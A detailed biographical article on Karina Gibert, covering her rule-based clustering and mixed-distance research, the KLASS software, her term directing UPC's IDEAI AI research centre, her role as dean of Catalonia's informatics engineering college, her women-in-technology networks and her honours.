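# Karina Gibert: computer scientist, former director of IDEAI-UPC and adviser on AI ethics

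## Training and research in statistics and artificial intelligence

Karina Gibert is a computer scientist and full professor at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona who combines statistics with artificial intelligence (AI) in her work. She co-founded UPC's AI research centre, IDEAI-UPC, and later directed it. Since 2023 she has also been dean of the Official College of Informatics Engineering of Catalonia, the profession's statutory body. Most of her research deals with the problem that specialists such as doctors and biologists can put only part of their knowledge into words, and ordinary statistical methods for grouping data do not use even that part.

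UPC's *Programa de Doctorat en Intel·ligència Artificial* describes the university as a public institution for research and higher education in engineering, architecture and the sciences. UPC's computer science school is the Barcelona School of Informatics (FIB). Gibert is a *catedràtica*, the Catalan term for the highest academic rank in Spain.

### Education and academic posts

Gibert earned her degree and doctorate in computer science at UPC, specialising in computational statistics and AI, according to Barcelona City Council's *Interview with Karina Gibert, AI and data science specialist* (2025). She then completed a postgraduate qualification in university teaching there in 1996, according to her CV, *Prof. Karina Gibert* (September 2023).

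The bibliography dblp lists Gibert's doctoral thesis as *L'us de la informació simbòlica en l'automatització del tractament estadístic de dominis poc estructurats* (1995), roughly "the use of symbolic information in automating the statistical treatment of ill-structured domains". The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Karina Gibert* entry also gives 1995. But *Clustering based on rules and Knowledge Discovery in ill-structured domains* (Gibert and Cortés, 1998) dates the thesis to 1994, and *Generalització de mètodes de density-based clustering a dades mixtes* (Mollá Santiago, 2014), a student project that Gibert supervised, gives November 1994. The earlier date is probably better, because it is more specific and comes from people close to the work. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists the supervisor as Ulises Cortés, a researcher in UPC's software department who by 1998 headed the university's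 doctoral programme in AI.

"Statistician" is therefore only half the description. Her degrees are in informatics and her supervisor worked in AI, yet the 1998 paper lists the thesis under the department of statistics and operations research, and her university page sits on that department's site. The department itself dates from 1987, when, according to UPC's *Statistics and Operations Research*, a university reform law brought together groups that had worked separately. One of her courses on UPC's AI degree has the same double address. UPC's *Preprocessament i Models Avançats d'Anàlisi de Dades* (2025), the course guide, names the informatics school as the responsible unit and the statistics department as the one that teaches it. (The guide has her as Carina Gibert Oliveras, which is useful to know when searching the university's records.)

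Gibert has taught at UPC since 1990 and became a full professor in November 2018. On her departmental page, she describes herself as a pioneer member of the Knowledge Engineering and Machine Learning Group (KEMLG), now part of IDEAI. She headed the group from 2013 to 2016. By her own count in 2023, she had published more than 450 works, including 44 articles in indexed journals, and had taken part in 45 competitively funded projects, 17 of them European.

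### Knowledge that experts cannot fully state

When Gibert started out, AI researchers had spent years on expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. In the 2025 interview with Barcelona City Council, she said this approach reached a crisis in the late 1980s because specialists were bad at explaining what they knew. Engineers had to ask a doctor how symptoms lead to a diagnosis, or a mechanic how to tell what is wrong with a car, but much of this knowledge was implicit, acquired through experience and used without conscious thought. Machine learning avoided this problem by working from past cases instead of explanations.

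Statisticians already had clustering, a technique that needs only cases and sorts them into groups of similar ones when nobody has defined the groups in advance. Gibert and Cortés argue that it performs badly in what they call ill-structured domains. These are complex fields where specialists barely agree, though each may have some idea of how to group the cases, and where the data usually mix measurements with categories. Their examples include mental disorders, sea sponges, fossils and stars.

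Standard clustering does not use what specialists already know, and it can produce classes they cannot interpret. It was also first developed for numerical data, so to use it on mixed data an analyst has to recode the categories or group the numbers into ranges, and either step loses information or introduces arbitrary choices. Expert systems are no better suited to these fields, because nobody can write a complete set of rules for them.

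Gibert and Cortés place their answer within knowledge discovery from data, the process of turning raw data into findings that people can interpret and use in decisions. Data mining, which uses algorithms to extract patterns, is one stage of that process. Someone must also prepare the data beforehand and interpret the patterns afterwards.

### Clustering based on rules

Their method lets a specialist state whatever he or she knows about the structure of the field and leaves the rest to the algorithm. The algorithm is hierarchical. It starts with every case on its own, joins neighbouring cases, then joins the resulting groups, and continues until it has a single tree. Cutting the tree at some height gives a set of classes. The full procedure has five steps:

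1. The program clusters all the cases without any rules. The specialist studies the classes and writes a first set of if-then rules.
2. The program applies the rules. Cases that satisfy a rule go into the class it names, and cases that no rule covers go into a residual class. If two rules send the same case to different classes, the specialist looks at the conflict and may rewrite the rules.
3. The program clusters the cases inside each rule-made class separately, so at this stage no group can cross a line that the specialist has drawn.
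4. It summarises each of those classes as a prototype, an artificial average case that carries the weight of all the cases behind it. It then clusters the prototypes together with the residual cases, which joins everything into one tree.
5. The specialist compares the new classes with the earlier ones. If they don't serve the purpose, he or she revises the rules and the program goes back to step 2.

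The condition in a rule can take any form, and the rules don't have to cover most of the field. Step 4 makes this workable because very broad and very narrow rules both end up as weighted points in the same tree. The specialist can learn from the result too, because an odd-looking class may bring to mind a distinction he or she had never put into words.

### Measuring distance when data mix numbers and categories

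All of this needs a distance between cases. A ten-year difference in age has an obvious size, but the difference between living alone and living with family does not. Gibert's master's thesis of 1991 already contained a "mixed distance" for such data, and Gibert and Cortés (1997), in *Weighting quantitative and qualitative variables in clustering methods*, set out its properties in detail. For two cases i and j it is:

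d²(i, j) = α · Σ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² / sₖ² + β · Σ dₖ²(i, j)

The part weighted by α covers the numerical variables. Here xᵢₖ is the value of case i on variable k, and sₖ² is the variance of that variable, which puts years and kilograms on the same scale. The part weighted by β covers the categorical variables. Its term dₖ² is 0 if cases i and j share a category and 1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ if they don't, where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of cases in the data with the same category as i and j, respectively. A mismatch involving a rare category therefore counts for more.

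Users can choose α and β. By default, α starts as the number of numerical variables divided by the largest squared numerical distance between any two cases, after trimming the most extreme 5% of values. β is calculated in the same way from the categorical variables, and the program then scales both to add up to 1. The 1998 paper also divides the categorical sum by the square of the number of categorical variables, while Mollá Santiago omits this divisor. With the default weights, the tree is the same either way, because the divisor also shrinks the largest categorical distance, which raises β to compensate.

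As an illustration, with invented data and no trimming, take four patients:

| Patient | Age | Household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | alone |
| B | 50 | family |
| C | 60 | alone |
| D | 70 | family |

The variance of the ages is 125. Between A and B, the age term is 10²/125 = 0.8, and the household term is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, since each category has two patients. Between A and C, the age term is 20²/125 = 3.2 and the household term is 0. The largest age term is 7.2, between A and D, and the largest household term is 1. The starting weights are therefore 1/7.2 and 1, which become α = 0.122 and β = 0.878 when scaled to sum to 1.

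The squared distance from A to B is then 0.122 × 0.8 + 0.878 × 1 = 0.976, and from A to C it is 0.122 × 3.2 = 0.390. Patient A's nearest neighbour is C, who is twenty years older but also lives alone. With equal weights of 0.5, the squared distances would be 0.9 and 1.6, and A's nearest neighbour would be B. So the choice of weights can change which patients are grouped together.

Now suppose a clinician adds the rule "if the patient is under 55, then working age". A and B then form their own class, regardless of the distances. Their prototype has an age of 45 and a household value that is half "alone" and half "family". It enters the final clustering alongside C and D as a single case with a weight of 2.

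Other researchers proposed similar measures. Gower's coefficient for mixed data, from 1971, is older than Gibert's measure and gives every mismatch between categories the same score. Ralambondrainy's measure is more similar to Gibert's. Mollá Santiago finds the resemblance surprising and treats the two as members of one family, with different justifications for the weights. In *Introducing semantic variables in mixed distance measures*, Gibert, Valls and Batet (2013) extended Gibert's measure to variables whose values are concepts, which can be closer or further apart in meaning.

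### Two tests from 1998

Gibert and Cortés tried the distance on a small dataset that other researchers had already used, which listed the display, RAM, ROM, processor and keyboard of 13 American microcomputers. The program produced four classes and automatically described them as machines with colour television displays, machines with black-and-white television displays, machines with Intel-type processors and one Hewlett-Packard. The descriptions work only in that order, because two of the black-and-white machines also have an Intel-type chip. The program put two machines in a different class from the one a local expert had given them, a difference of 0.15, compared with 0.46 for an earlier method, Michalski's conceptual clustering.

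This is a good result but fairly weak evidence, because only one expert took part and the four-class grouping used for the comparison followed the display alone. The test also involved no rules, so it assessed only the distance, not the full method.

To test the effect of rules, Gibert and Cortés simulated 150 points, 50 in each of three equal cubes, and treated the coordinates as the width, height and length of boxes. Without rules, their program and two statistical packages, SPSS and SPAD, all recovered the three cubes. They then added two rules, which classed a box as tall if it was at least as high as it was wide and as short otherwise. The new tree divided first into 74 tall boxes and 76 short ones, and the three cubes reappeared inside each half. They concluded that strong structure in the data survives an expert's rules. The example supports this at least for groups as clear as these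 cubes. They acknowledged that comparisons between classifications were still informal and that their main test of quality was whether an expert could interpret the result.

### The KLASS software

These tests used KLASS, a program Gibert has developed since 1989. According to Mollá Santiago, the February 1991 version could cluster mixed data with the new distance, and the November 1994 version, part of the doctoral thesis, added rule-based clustering.

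Gibert wrote KLASS in Lisp for Unix workstations, but UPC had trouble keeping its Lisp licence, and outside collaborators needed both Lisp and the full source code to run the program. In 2002 a student project began rebuilding it in Java, and others continued the work module by module. The Java version gained clustering based on rules in 2007. Users can now load a table of data, summarise the variables, write and evaluate rules, choose among several distances, build and cut a tree, and get a description of the resulting classes.

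In 2014, Mollá Santiago contributed density-based clustering, which looks for crowded regions in the data and treats isolated cases as noise. The well-known free packages ELKI and Weka already had such methods, but she found that neither offered a distance measure for mixed data. She reports testing KLASS with 10,000 records, a respectable number for a program built largely through student projects.

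### From describing classes to explainable AI

A tree of clusters is of little use to doctors unless they can tell what the patients in each class have in common. The 1998 version of KLASS therefore described each class by the values that occur only in that class. Such values are scarce in ill-structured domains, so Gibert and her students looked for better descriptions. In *Caracterización e Interpretación Automática de Descripciones Conceptuales en Dominios poco Estructurados*, Vázquez and Gibert (2002) generated descriptions from numerical variables as fuzzy rules, which allow a case to satisfy a condition to some degree. In a 2010 doctoral thesis supervised by Gibert, Pérez Bonilla proposed a way to build a system of concepts describing the classes that hierarchical clustering produces. She noted that statisticians had hardly treated the problem formally, perhaps because it concerns meaning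 more than calculation.

This line of work led Gibert towards explainable AI, which develops methods to help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. In her 2023 CV, she describes her effort to narrow the gap between data-driven methods and actual decisions as closely aligned with this newer field. The two overlap only partly, because describing a cluster shows a specialist what its members share, whereas much of the work in explainable AI aims to account for a single prediction by a model too complex to read.

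### Applied projects

The early applications of KLASS included sea sponges, stars of the Milky Way and thyroid tests. Gibert then developed a lasting interest in health, and sat on the expert committee of the Guttmann hospital, a neurorehabilitation centre, from 2005 to 2018. The hospital supplied real data for Mollá Santiago's project, consisting of neuropsychological test results and characteristics of the patients' injuries. Mollá Santiago ran the density-based methods on the numerical data, then again with the mixed distance, and compared the groups with those from an older KLASS method.

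Gibert also worked on K4Care, a European e-health project, and led Diet4You, which aimed to recommend personalised diets using data on people's health, lifestyle and gene expression (how active particular genes are). These data combine measurements and categories, much like the data the mixed distance is meant for.

In May 2020, she became principal investigator of INSESS-COVID19, a project to discover new forms of social vulnerability caused by the COVID-19 crisis. Clustering would be a natural method for this, since new kinds of hardship have no agreed categories. From 2019 to 2023, she was also a researcher on GAVIUS, a project on the digital transformation of social services.

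## The IDEAI research centre and her term as director

In February 2021, nine months into INSESS-COVID19, Gibert became director of IDEAI-UPC, the university's Intelligent Data Science and Artificial Intelligence research centre. She had helped found it just over three years earlier. IDEAI combines existing research groups, and its members work in most branches of AI, including machine learning, language processing, image analysis and speech recognition.

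### Why UPC joined its AI groups

*IDEAI*, an article written by the university's technology centre, CIT UPC, in IDEAI's early days, gives the reasons. Companies had taken up AI enthusiastically, and young researchers were leaving the university to work for them. UPC also wanted to compete for large projects under Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, pass more technology to local industry and attract students from abroad. No single group was large enough to do all this.

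Six groups came together in the centre: knowledge engineering (GREC), knowledge engineering and machine learning (KEMLG, Gibert's group), image and video processing (GPI), natural language processing (GPLN), speech (VEU) and soft computing (SOCO), which covers methods that tolerate imprecision, such as fuzzy logic. Together they had published more than 800 journal articles, won more than 320 competitive projects and supervised more than 120 doctoral theses, mostly before the centre was founded.

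CIT UPC also reports that the groups were winning about 12 new projects a year, with returns of almost €1 million over four years. That is roughly €20,000 per project, very little for competitive research, so the figure probably covers only part of the income.

The trade publication ESMARTCITY (2019) described IDEAI as a research centre "without walls", meaning that it organised people who already worked at UPC. It did not include all of the university's AI research. UPC (2022) lists 15 groups and laboratories in its AI portfolio, while IDEAI has seven. The seventh may be IA-DAIS, which is listed just before the six founding groups.

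### Founding and governance

UPC created the centre in October 2017, according to FIB's *Karina Gibert, nova directora d'IDEAI* (2021). Gibert's own profiles give 2018. Her CV on the University of the Balearic Islands website appears to say January 2018, and DES's *Karina Gibert Oliveras*, a conference speaker profile, has "2018-". Both years could be right if UPC approved the centre in autumn 2017 and it started work around the time its first director, Cecilio Angulo, took office in February 2018, but the formal act behind each date remains unclear.

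Gibert was the centre's secretary from 2017 to 2021, while Angulo directed it. Both profiles attach the year 2018 to the phrase "director and co-founder", so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that she has been director since then.

Gibert can fairly be called a co-founder of IDEAI, along with colleagues from the other five groups. In its notice congratulating her as the new director, FIB credits her with a very active part in creating the centre and notes that she sat on its management team from the beginning, representing KEMLG. Such a notice is bound to be generous, but her seat on the team is a matter of fact.

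The management team has one representative from each group. The directorship rotates between the groups every three years. As director, Gibert shared the management of the centre with the other groups, so she shouldn't be credited with everything it did during her term.

### The centre before her term

UPC officially opened the centre on 3 April 2019, more than a year after Angulo took office. CIT UPC's *IDEAI, the UPC Intelligent Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (2019) lists three strategic areas for the centre's research: education; environmental systems and sustainability; and inclusion, health and well-being. Gibert's applied work fits within the last two.

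By then the centre had organised an ethics day for technical universities and started five doctoral theses jointly with companies. It had also joined the Catalan Association for Artificial Intelligence (ACIA). Through IDEAI, UPC joined AI4EU, a European project with about 60 other research centres. An agreement between UPC and Siemens led to another project, which in turn led to a joint competence centre.

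Angulo also looked for local partners. IIIA-CSIC's *Tres años de experiencia en IDEAI-UPC*, which announces a talk at the Spanish research council's AI institute near Barcelona, expresses the hope that some of IDEAI's projects might lead to collaboration between the two centres.

### Projects and alliances under Gibert

Gibert took over as director on 18 February 2021, at a meeting with Angulo and the rector, Francesc Torres. UPC Image Processing Group's *Karina Gibert, new head of IDEAI* (2021) includes a photograph of the meeting. UPC's bachelor's degree in AI, the first official one in Catalonia, was due to start that September, and IDEAI-UPC claims in *About IDEAI* to have played a key role in creating it. The idea predated Gibert's directorship, since a degree in "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics" was already among the centre's plans under Angulo, but she was then on the management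 team and may well have contributed.

On that page, IDEAI-UPC also reports 10 European projects, more than 20 national or local ones, and over €8 million in funded projects since 2017. The text predates September 2021, so nearly all of the €8 million must have come in before Gibert became director or within her first few months.

In July 2021 the Catalan government created the Artificial Intelligence Research Alliance (AIRA), with IDEAI as one of five founding centres. The others were the Spanish research council's AI institute, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, the Computer Vision Centre and the Institute of Robotics and Industrial Informatics. Under the Generalitat de Catalunya's *Acord del Govern pel qual es crea l’Aliança de Recerca en Intel·ligència* (2021), the five centres were to plan research together, recruit and keep talent, and explain AI to businesses and the public. They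 had four months to sign an agreement on governance and on the staff and money each would provide, then three months to write a strategic plan. The alliance was initially to last three years.

AIRA also committed its members to promoting women's careers in AI research, avoiding racial and gender bias in the technology, and giving priority to ethical AI, which are also Gibert's themes. In her CV at UIB, she lists AIRA among the parts of the government's AI strategy that she helped to write or put into practice. Five institutions and two government departments prepared the alliance, and work on it began in 2020, so the CV entry is not enough to attribute the equality clause to her.

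Most of the centre's technical projects belong to particular groups or researchers; INSESS-COVID19 was Gibert's. The centre also publicised StairwAI, a project that invited small and medium-sized companies to apply for help improving their products with AI. UPC (2026) highlights two other IDEAI projects. DigiPatICS developed algorithms to improve cancer diagnosis in Catalonia's public hospitals, and UPCxels is a secure environment where organisations in farming and food, mobility and logistics can share data and test services. UPC credits both to the centre and does not link Gibert to either.

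### The 2022 summer school

In June 2022, IDEAI organised a school in Barcelona on explainable and trustworthy AI, the centre's activity that most clearly matched Gibert's own research. It combined the 19th Advanced Course on AI (ACAI) of EurAI, the European association for AI, with the second summer school of TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI. According to FIB's *EurIA and TAILOR Summer School 2022* (2022), the school ran from 13 to 17 June and was open to all doctoral students. The programme included keynotes, lectures, practical sessions, tutorials and a doctoral consortium where students could discuss their theses.

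The lecturers came from several institutions. IDEAI-UPC's *Lecturers* (2022) lists Núria Agell, a professor at the ESADE business school in Barcelona whose UPC doctorate was on qualitative reasoning, a branch of AI.

One tutorial, *Framing Trust in Medical AI* (Juarez, 2022), began with the reasons doctors hesitate to use AI in daily practice. It covered the EU's ethics guidelines and its rules on data protection and medical devices, then introduced popular methods for explaining a model's output. LIME makes small changes to a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model that is valid only for similar cases. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by how much each contributed, using a rule from game theory. Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most affected the result. All three explain individual predictions, unlike Gibert's descriptions of clusters.

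### Public outreach and women in AI

UPC and the Catalan government's digital policy department offered the general public an introductory AI course called CiutadanIA, a play on the Catalan words for "citizenship" and "AI". According to IDEAI-UPC's news pages, the course won second prize in ACIA's awards for AI outreach. The centre also made short videos and devoted a section of its website to Z-Inspection, a process in which experts from different disciplines assess whether an AI system is trustworthy.

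Top Rosies Talent, a training programme meant to bring more women into AI careers, had awarded its first diplomas by about early 2023. The centre also promoted the Barcelona editions of Women in Data Science, a conference series that began at Stanford University. Gibert has a close personal link to the series and became its Barcelona ambassador in 2021, according to *We need to turn the education system upside down to its core* (Calsina, 2025). CiutadanIA and Top Rosies Talent suit her interests just as well, but the centre presents them in its headlines as joint or institutional programmes.

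In 2019, when Angulo was director and Gibert secretary, IDEAI-UPC was already publicising a workshop for women, talks on women in IT and awards for women in technology. Gibert, one of the centre's most committed advocates for women in AI, became director in 2021.

The centre's headlines from 2022 and 2023 are a poor measure of how busy it was, because they mix news of members' projects and prizes with general stories about AI, including one about an android that a company had appointed as chief executive and another about dating apps.

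### The end of her term

A three-year term would have ended in February 2024, but WiDS Barcelona (2024) listed Gibert as director in its conference booklet that March. Calsina introduced her as director in January 2025, and so did Barcelona City Council in its interview that May. However, a 2025 speaker profile for DevBcn, a software developers' conference, describes her as the centre's "co-founder and former director".

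If every title was correct when it appeared, she stepped down in 2025, after more than four years as director. But journalists and event organisers often reuse old biographies. The March 2024 booklet, for example, still lists her as the conference's "2022 ambassador". She may have left in 2024, with the old title staying in use for a year or more. No available record confirms the date.

She had left by 2026, when IDEAI-UPC described her on its home page as its former director. The director that August was Jordi Delgado, whom Medina Cirera (2026) quoted in *ConfIA is born, a network of universities for responsible AI* about UPC joining a new network of ten Spanish universities. UPC joined through IDEAI, and the network's president is Ulises Cortés, Gibert's doctoral supervisor. It is not clear when Delgado took over, so someone else may have been director between Gibert and him.

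### Size and the move to the LEIA building

The centre has published or supplied several counts of its staff, and they use different categories:

| Date | Source | Researchers | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | ESMARTCITY | more than 50 full-time | 150 doctoral and master's |
| February 2021 | FIB | 65 permanent | not given |
| 2021 | IDEAI-UPC | about 70 permanent | 150 doctoral |
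| April 2026 | UPC | more than 80 full-time; 72 permanent senior | 150 doctoral and master's |
| 2026 | IDEAI-UPC | more than 50 permanent | not given |

The most comparable figures are the 65 permanent researchers in February 2021 and the 72 permanent senior researchers in April 2026. They suggest modest growth, or somewhat more if "senior" excludes some permanent staff. The figure of more than 80 full-time researchers may include people on temporary contracts, so comparing it with the 65 could exaggerate the increase. The centre seems to have grown faster before Gibert's term, when it went from six groups to seven. The student total is 150 in both 2019 and 2026, which looks like a round number that nobody has updated.

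FIB called IDEAI the largest AI research centre in Spain in 2021. The centre's own wording that year, "one of the biggest", is safer.

In April 2026 UPC announced a building for IDEAI, which had been a centre without walls. IDEAI is one of three main occupants of LEIA UPC, a 5,000-square-metre building on the university's North Diagonal Campus, formerly called Nexus I, that used to house research-intensive companies. The other two are inLab FIB, the informatics school's innovation laboratory, and ThinkUPC, which provides digital services to companies and public administrations. UPC hopes that sharing a building will help the three work together. UPC says its whole network transferred AI-related knowledge and technology worth about €50 million in 2025, but it does not give IDEAI's share.

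LEIA is also the name of the university's AI strategy, which covers governance, teaching, research, management, staff training and technology. Angulo helped prepare it. In January 2025 the then rector, Daniel Crespo, made him delegate for AI and asked him to propose a strategy for the whole university, according to rdlab's *UPC’s rector appoints professor Cecilio Angulo as new IA delegate* (2025). UPC's announcement of the programme mentions no comparable role for Gibert.

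## Professional bodies, women's networks and honours

While directing IDEAI, Gibert also rose through professional organisations. In spring 2023 she became dean of the Official College of Informatics Engineering of Catalonia (COEINF), a professional post rather than a university one.

### What a professional college and its dean can do

A Spanish *colegio profesional* is a public-law corporation that a parliament creates to represent and regulate a profession. Its members run it. *Ley 3/2001, de 9 de abril, de Creación del Colegio Oficial* (BOE, 2001) created COEINF in April 2001 and opens it to people with a full university degree in informatics who ask to join.

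BOE's *Real Decreto 518/2015, de 19 de junio* (2015) contains the general statutes for all such colleges in Spain. It gives them many tasks, including advising public authorities, defending the interests of members and their clients, disciplining members, and giving courts the names of possible expert witnesses. The colleges must also watch over the constitutional rules on computing, which protect people's honour and privacy.

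Membership of a college is voluntary unless a law requires it, so a college normally cannot keep anyone out of the profession and can discipline only its own members. It checks a project only when the client asks, and then it checks the author's identity and qualifications and whether the paperwork is complete, but not the technical content.

The dean is the college's legal representative, chairs its general assembly and governing board, ensures their decisions are carried out, and can act alone in urgent cases. The assembly, which is open to every member, must approve the budget, accounts and annual plan. As dean, Gibert can speak for the profession and has access to ministries and consultative councils, but she has no authority over companies that build AI systems.

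### From member 345 to dean

Gibert dates her membership of COEINF to 1991, ten years before the college existed, and gives her membership number as 345. She most likely joined the Catalan Association of Informatics Engineers and kept her number when the college took over. The 2001 law put the association's board in charge of setting up the college. Her Spanish CV calls her a founding member, but it uses that phrase for a list of societies, so "early member" is safer.

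She joined the college's leadership in May 2017 as vice-dean for big data, data science and AI. From that September she represented COEINF on the big data committee of UNE, Spain's standards body, and from December 2019 she also represented it on UNE's AI committee. In June 2020 she moved to a new post, vice-dean for equality and ethics. According to FIB's *Karina Gibert, honorary mention of the IEC Creu Casas Award* (2021), she had created the post herself.

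Sources differ slightly on when she became dean. Barcelona City Council and Gibert's university page give April 2023, while her CV from that September gives May. The college may have held the election in April and the handover in May. The university page also lists her as dean from June 2020, which must be a mistake, because her second term as vice-dean began then and a newspaper still called her vice-dean in September 2021.

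Since 2023 she has also been one of two vice-presidents of the General Council of Informatics Engineering Colleges (CCII), which coordinates the colleges and represents them nationally. She began representing the council on the AI committee of ISO, the international standards organisation, in March 2021. Vice-presidents serve four-year terms and can hold the same post for at most two terms in a row.

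Barcelona City Council still described her as dean in May 2025. A college's board must face an election at least every four years, so a full term that began in spring 2023 would end by spring 2027. The only evidence for her vice-presidency is her own profiles from 2023. A full term in that post would run until 2027, but she may have left early.

### Scientific societies

Gibert has belonged to ACIA, the Catalan AI association, since 1995. She chaired the scientific committee of its international conference in Vic in 2013 and the conference itself in Roses in 2018. She also edited an issue of the journal *AI Communications* about AI in the association.

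Gibert has organised workshops and sessions on data mining for the International Environmental Modelling and Software Society (iEMSs) since 2002. The society elected her a fellow in July 2007, and she joined its board in July 2016. She became an editor of its journal, *Environmental Modelling & Software*, in January 2018, and that year edited or co-edited two special issues on environmental data science, one about air pollution and the water cycle and the other about climate change and ecological footprints. She has also sat on the International Association for Statistical Computing's committee on data mining and knowledge discovery since July 2015.

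### The women's networks

Gibert founded donesCOEINF, the college's gender commission, in May 2018 (*dones* is Catalan for "women"). The commission tries to interest girls in computing and make women working in the field more visible. In April 2020 she started PrEInF, a web portal that promotes computer engineering to women. The commission also persuaded the college to rename its award for the best chief information officer of the year after Joan Clarke, the mathematician who worked with Alan Turing.

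A second group, donesIAcat, does similar work within ACIA. Gibert's university page dates it to 8 March 2019 in one place and March 2018 in another. The later date is better supported, since it also appears in her CV and FIB says the group came after donesCOEINF. She lists herself as founder of a third group, the Red de Mujeres del Sector Digital ("network of women in the digital sector"), dated 25 November 2019. She says little about its work and leaves it out of her 2023 CV.

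She gives different accounts of her role in some other groups. On her university page, she says she founded five, including the women's group of the association of Catalan professional colleges. In her CV, she calls herself a member of that group and its head of communications. She also says there that she co-founded Mujeres en Ingeniería Informática ("women in informatics engineering"), the gender commission of CCII. This is consistent with FIB's *New CCII gender commission* (2022), which lists donesCOEINF among the commission's founders, together with six other colleges.

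Her other posts in this area are with international networks. For Women in Data Science, she was co-ambassador in Barcelona in 2021 and has been ambassador since January 2022. She has been vice-president of the Barcelona women's chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) since 2022. Calsina places that chapter in "Information-Centric Networking", probably a misreading of "BCN", short for Barcelona.

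### Why Gibert says the choice is not free

In an interview with Bruguera (2021) for the newspaper *El Punt Avui*, Gibert argued that women who avoid technology degrees are not choosing freely. She said that family, school and the media associate girls with care and social activities from early childhood, through everything from presents to advertising. Girls rarely see a woman technologist on television or know one personally, and by the time they choose a degree, they already identify with a stereotype.

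Her practical point is that if girls lose interest in technology early, universities cannot solve the problem by treating applicants equally, and someone has to reach the girls while they are still at school. That holds however one defines freedom, even if upbringing influences men's choice of career as well as women's.

She also argued that organisations exclude women without meaning to, for example in job advertisements. She said that men apply if they meet 60% of the listed requirements and women only if they meet 80% to 90%, so an employer who lists everything desirable will put off qualified women. She did not name the research behind these figures. In her view, the same thing happens whenever people design or communicate something without considering how women will respond, and a few special events each year cannot make up for it.

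Gibert realised that in twenty years nobody had asked her to sit on an examining panel for a master's thesis. Around 2015, she began to see such experiences as the result of being a woman rather than of her ability at work. She estimated that volunteers like her did 80% of the work on the gender gap, and wanted institutions to pay for more of it.

By Gibert's figures, women made up 25% of students on technology degrees in 2021 but only 12% in informatics engineering, up from 7% three years earlier. She saw the rise as an early effect of the campaigns. The timing is consistent with this, as donesCOEINF began in 2018, but girls in primary school then could not have reached university by 2021, so any effect must have come from work with older pupils. It is also unclear whether the 12% covers all Catalan informatics degrees or only FIB's. Women's share of students can also differ a good deal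 from their share of the sector's workforce.

Gibert feared that women would soon be shut out of much of the labour market, citing international studies that predicted more than 85% of jobs would be in technology by 2025. That prediction was wrong if it meant jobs in the technology sector, and is plausible only if it meant jobs that require some digital skills. Her concern about women missing out on well-paid technical careers is still valid without that prediction.

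### Top Secret Rosies

Gibert was scientific director of Top Secret Rosies, an online course in AI that UPC launched with the organisation SokoTech. The name honours six women who programmed ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in the 1940s. The course was for women who had recently graduated or were in the last year of a degree in science, technology, engineering, arts or mathematics. Gibert expected faster results from training them than from starting with the general public.

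Women from IDEAI taught the course, which focused on health, well-being and quality of life and gave a lot of attention to ethics. Gibert chose these subjects partly to counter the image of computing she met in schools, where girls described an unkempt programmer in a bunker, eating over the keyboard. Fifty women expressed interest and the organisers selected twenty. After the lessons, the students took on a challenge with support from companies, and the winners received a scholarship for the official master's degree in AI that UPC runs with two other Catalan universities. All participants met possible employers and women working in technology.

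The project closed with a ceremony on 20 December 2021 and was a finalist in that year's awards from AMETIC, the Spanish technology industry association. The course had fifty candidates for twenty places, which suggests there was demand. It is harder to tell whether it led more women into AI, because the published figures do not show how many of the twenty later worked in the field. Top Rosies Talent, which Gibert dates from 2022, appears to be the project's successor.

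### Awards before the Parliament's medal

Gibert's main honours before 2025 were:

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Category or stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Elected fellow | iEMSs | not given |
| 2013 | HackingBullipedia Global Challenge | El Bulli Foundation and Telefónica | GENESIS, a system to support creativity in cooking |
| 2018 | donaTIC award | Government of Catalonia | academic or researcher |
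| 2021 and 2022 | Creu Casas honorary mentions | Institut d'Estudis Catalans | academic career and example to future generations |
| 2022 | Ada Byron Award | Galician engineering college | not given |
| 2022 | National Informatics Engineering Award | CCII | digital dissemination |
| 2023 | WomenTech award | Women360 | not given |

A team of seven from her research group, which she led, won the 2013 prize. Contestants proposed ideas for the Bullipedia, a project connected with the chef Ferran Adrià.

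Gibert received an honorary mention two years in a row in the Creu Casas prize, "Women to Change the World", awarded by Catalonia's academy of sciences and humanities. According to FIB's *Karina Gibert, Creu Casas Award of the Institut d'Estudis Catalans* (2022), the academy gave her the second mention for bringing technology closer to female students, and particularly valued her inspiring profile and her work against gender blindness in technological fields.

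Gibert received the Ada Byron Award from a Galician professional college like her own. Her university page calls it an "engineering school", a mistranslation of *colegio*. The national award also came from within the profession. Both of her CVs date it to 2022, the year before she became vice-president of the council that gives it. The two prizes are good evidence of her standing among computer engineers, but weaker evidence of her reputation outside the profession.

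Her project on social vulnerability in the pandemic, INSESS-COVID19, was a finalist in the European Social Services Awards in 2021. The awards included a public vote, and her university page carried an appeal to support the project.

### The gold Medal of Honour

The Parliament of Catalonia gave Gibert its gold Medal of Honour in October 2025. It is her most prominent honour and the least connected to her profession. The Parliament's governing Bureau chose her on 30 September, along with the Federation of Athenaeums of Catalonia, a federation of local cultural associations known as *ateneus*, according to Ara's *The Parliament will award the Chamber's gold medal* (2025), published the same day.

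The Bureau's decision was unanimous, according to FIB (2026). The resolution honours "her contribution to the governance of artificial intelligence" and her role in raising awareness of the need to develop and use the technology ethically and responsibly. The Parliament's president, Josep Rull, called it "an immense honour" to recognise the recipients. Her 2007 iEMSs fellowship came from a scientific society, but this citation concerns her public work, and the passage FIB quotes does not mention her research.

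The Parliament presented the medal on 29 October 2025, according to Federació d’Ateneus de Catalunya's *Memòria d’activitats 2025*. An agenda notice from the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025), whose director planned to attend, gives the same date, with the ceremony at 6 p.m. in the Parliament's auditorium. It also lists two posthumous recipients, the activists Josep Gassó and Enric Morist. FIB's notice is dated 11 March 2026 but describes the Bureau's decision as made "today" and the ceremony as still to come on 29 October, so readers could date the medal a year too late. FIB may have reposted an older text.

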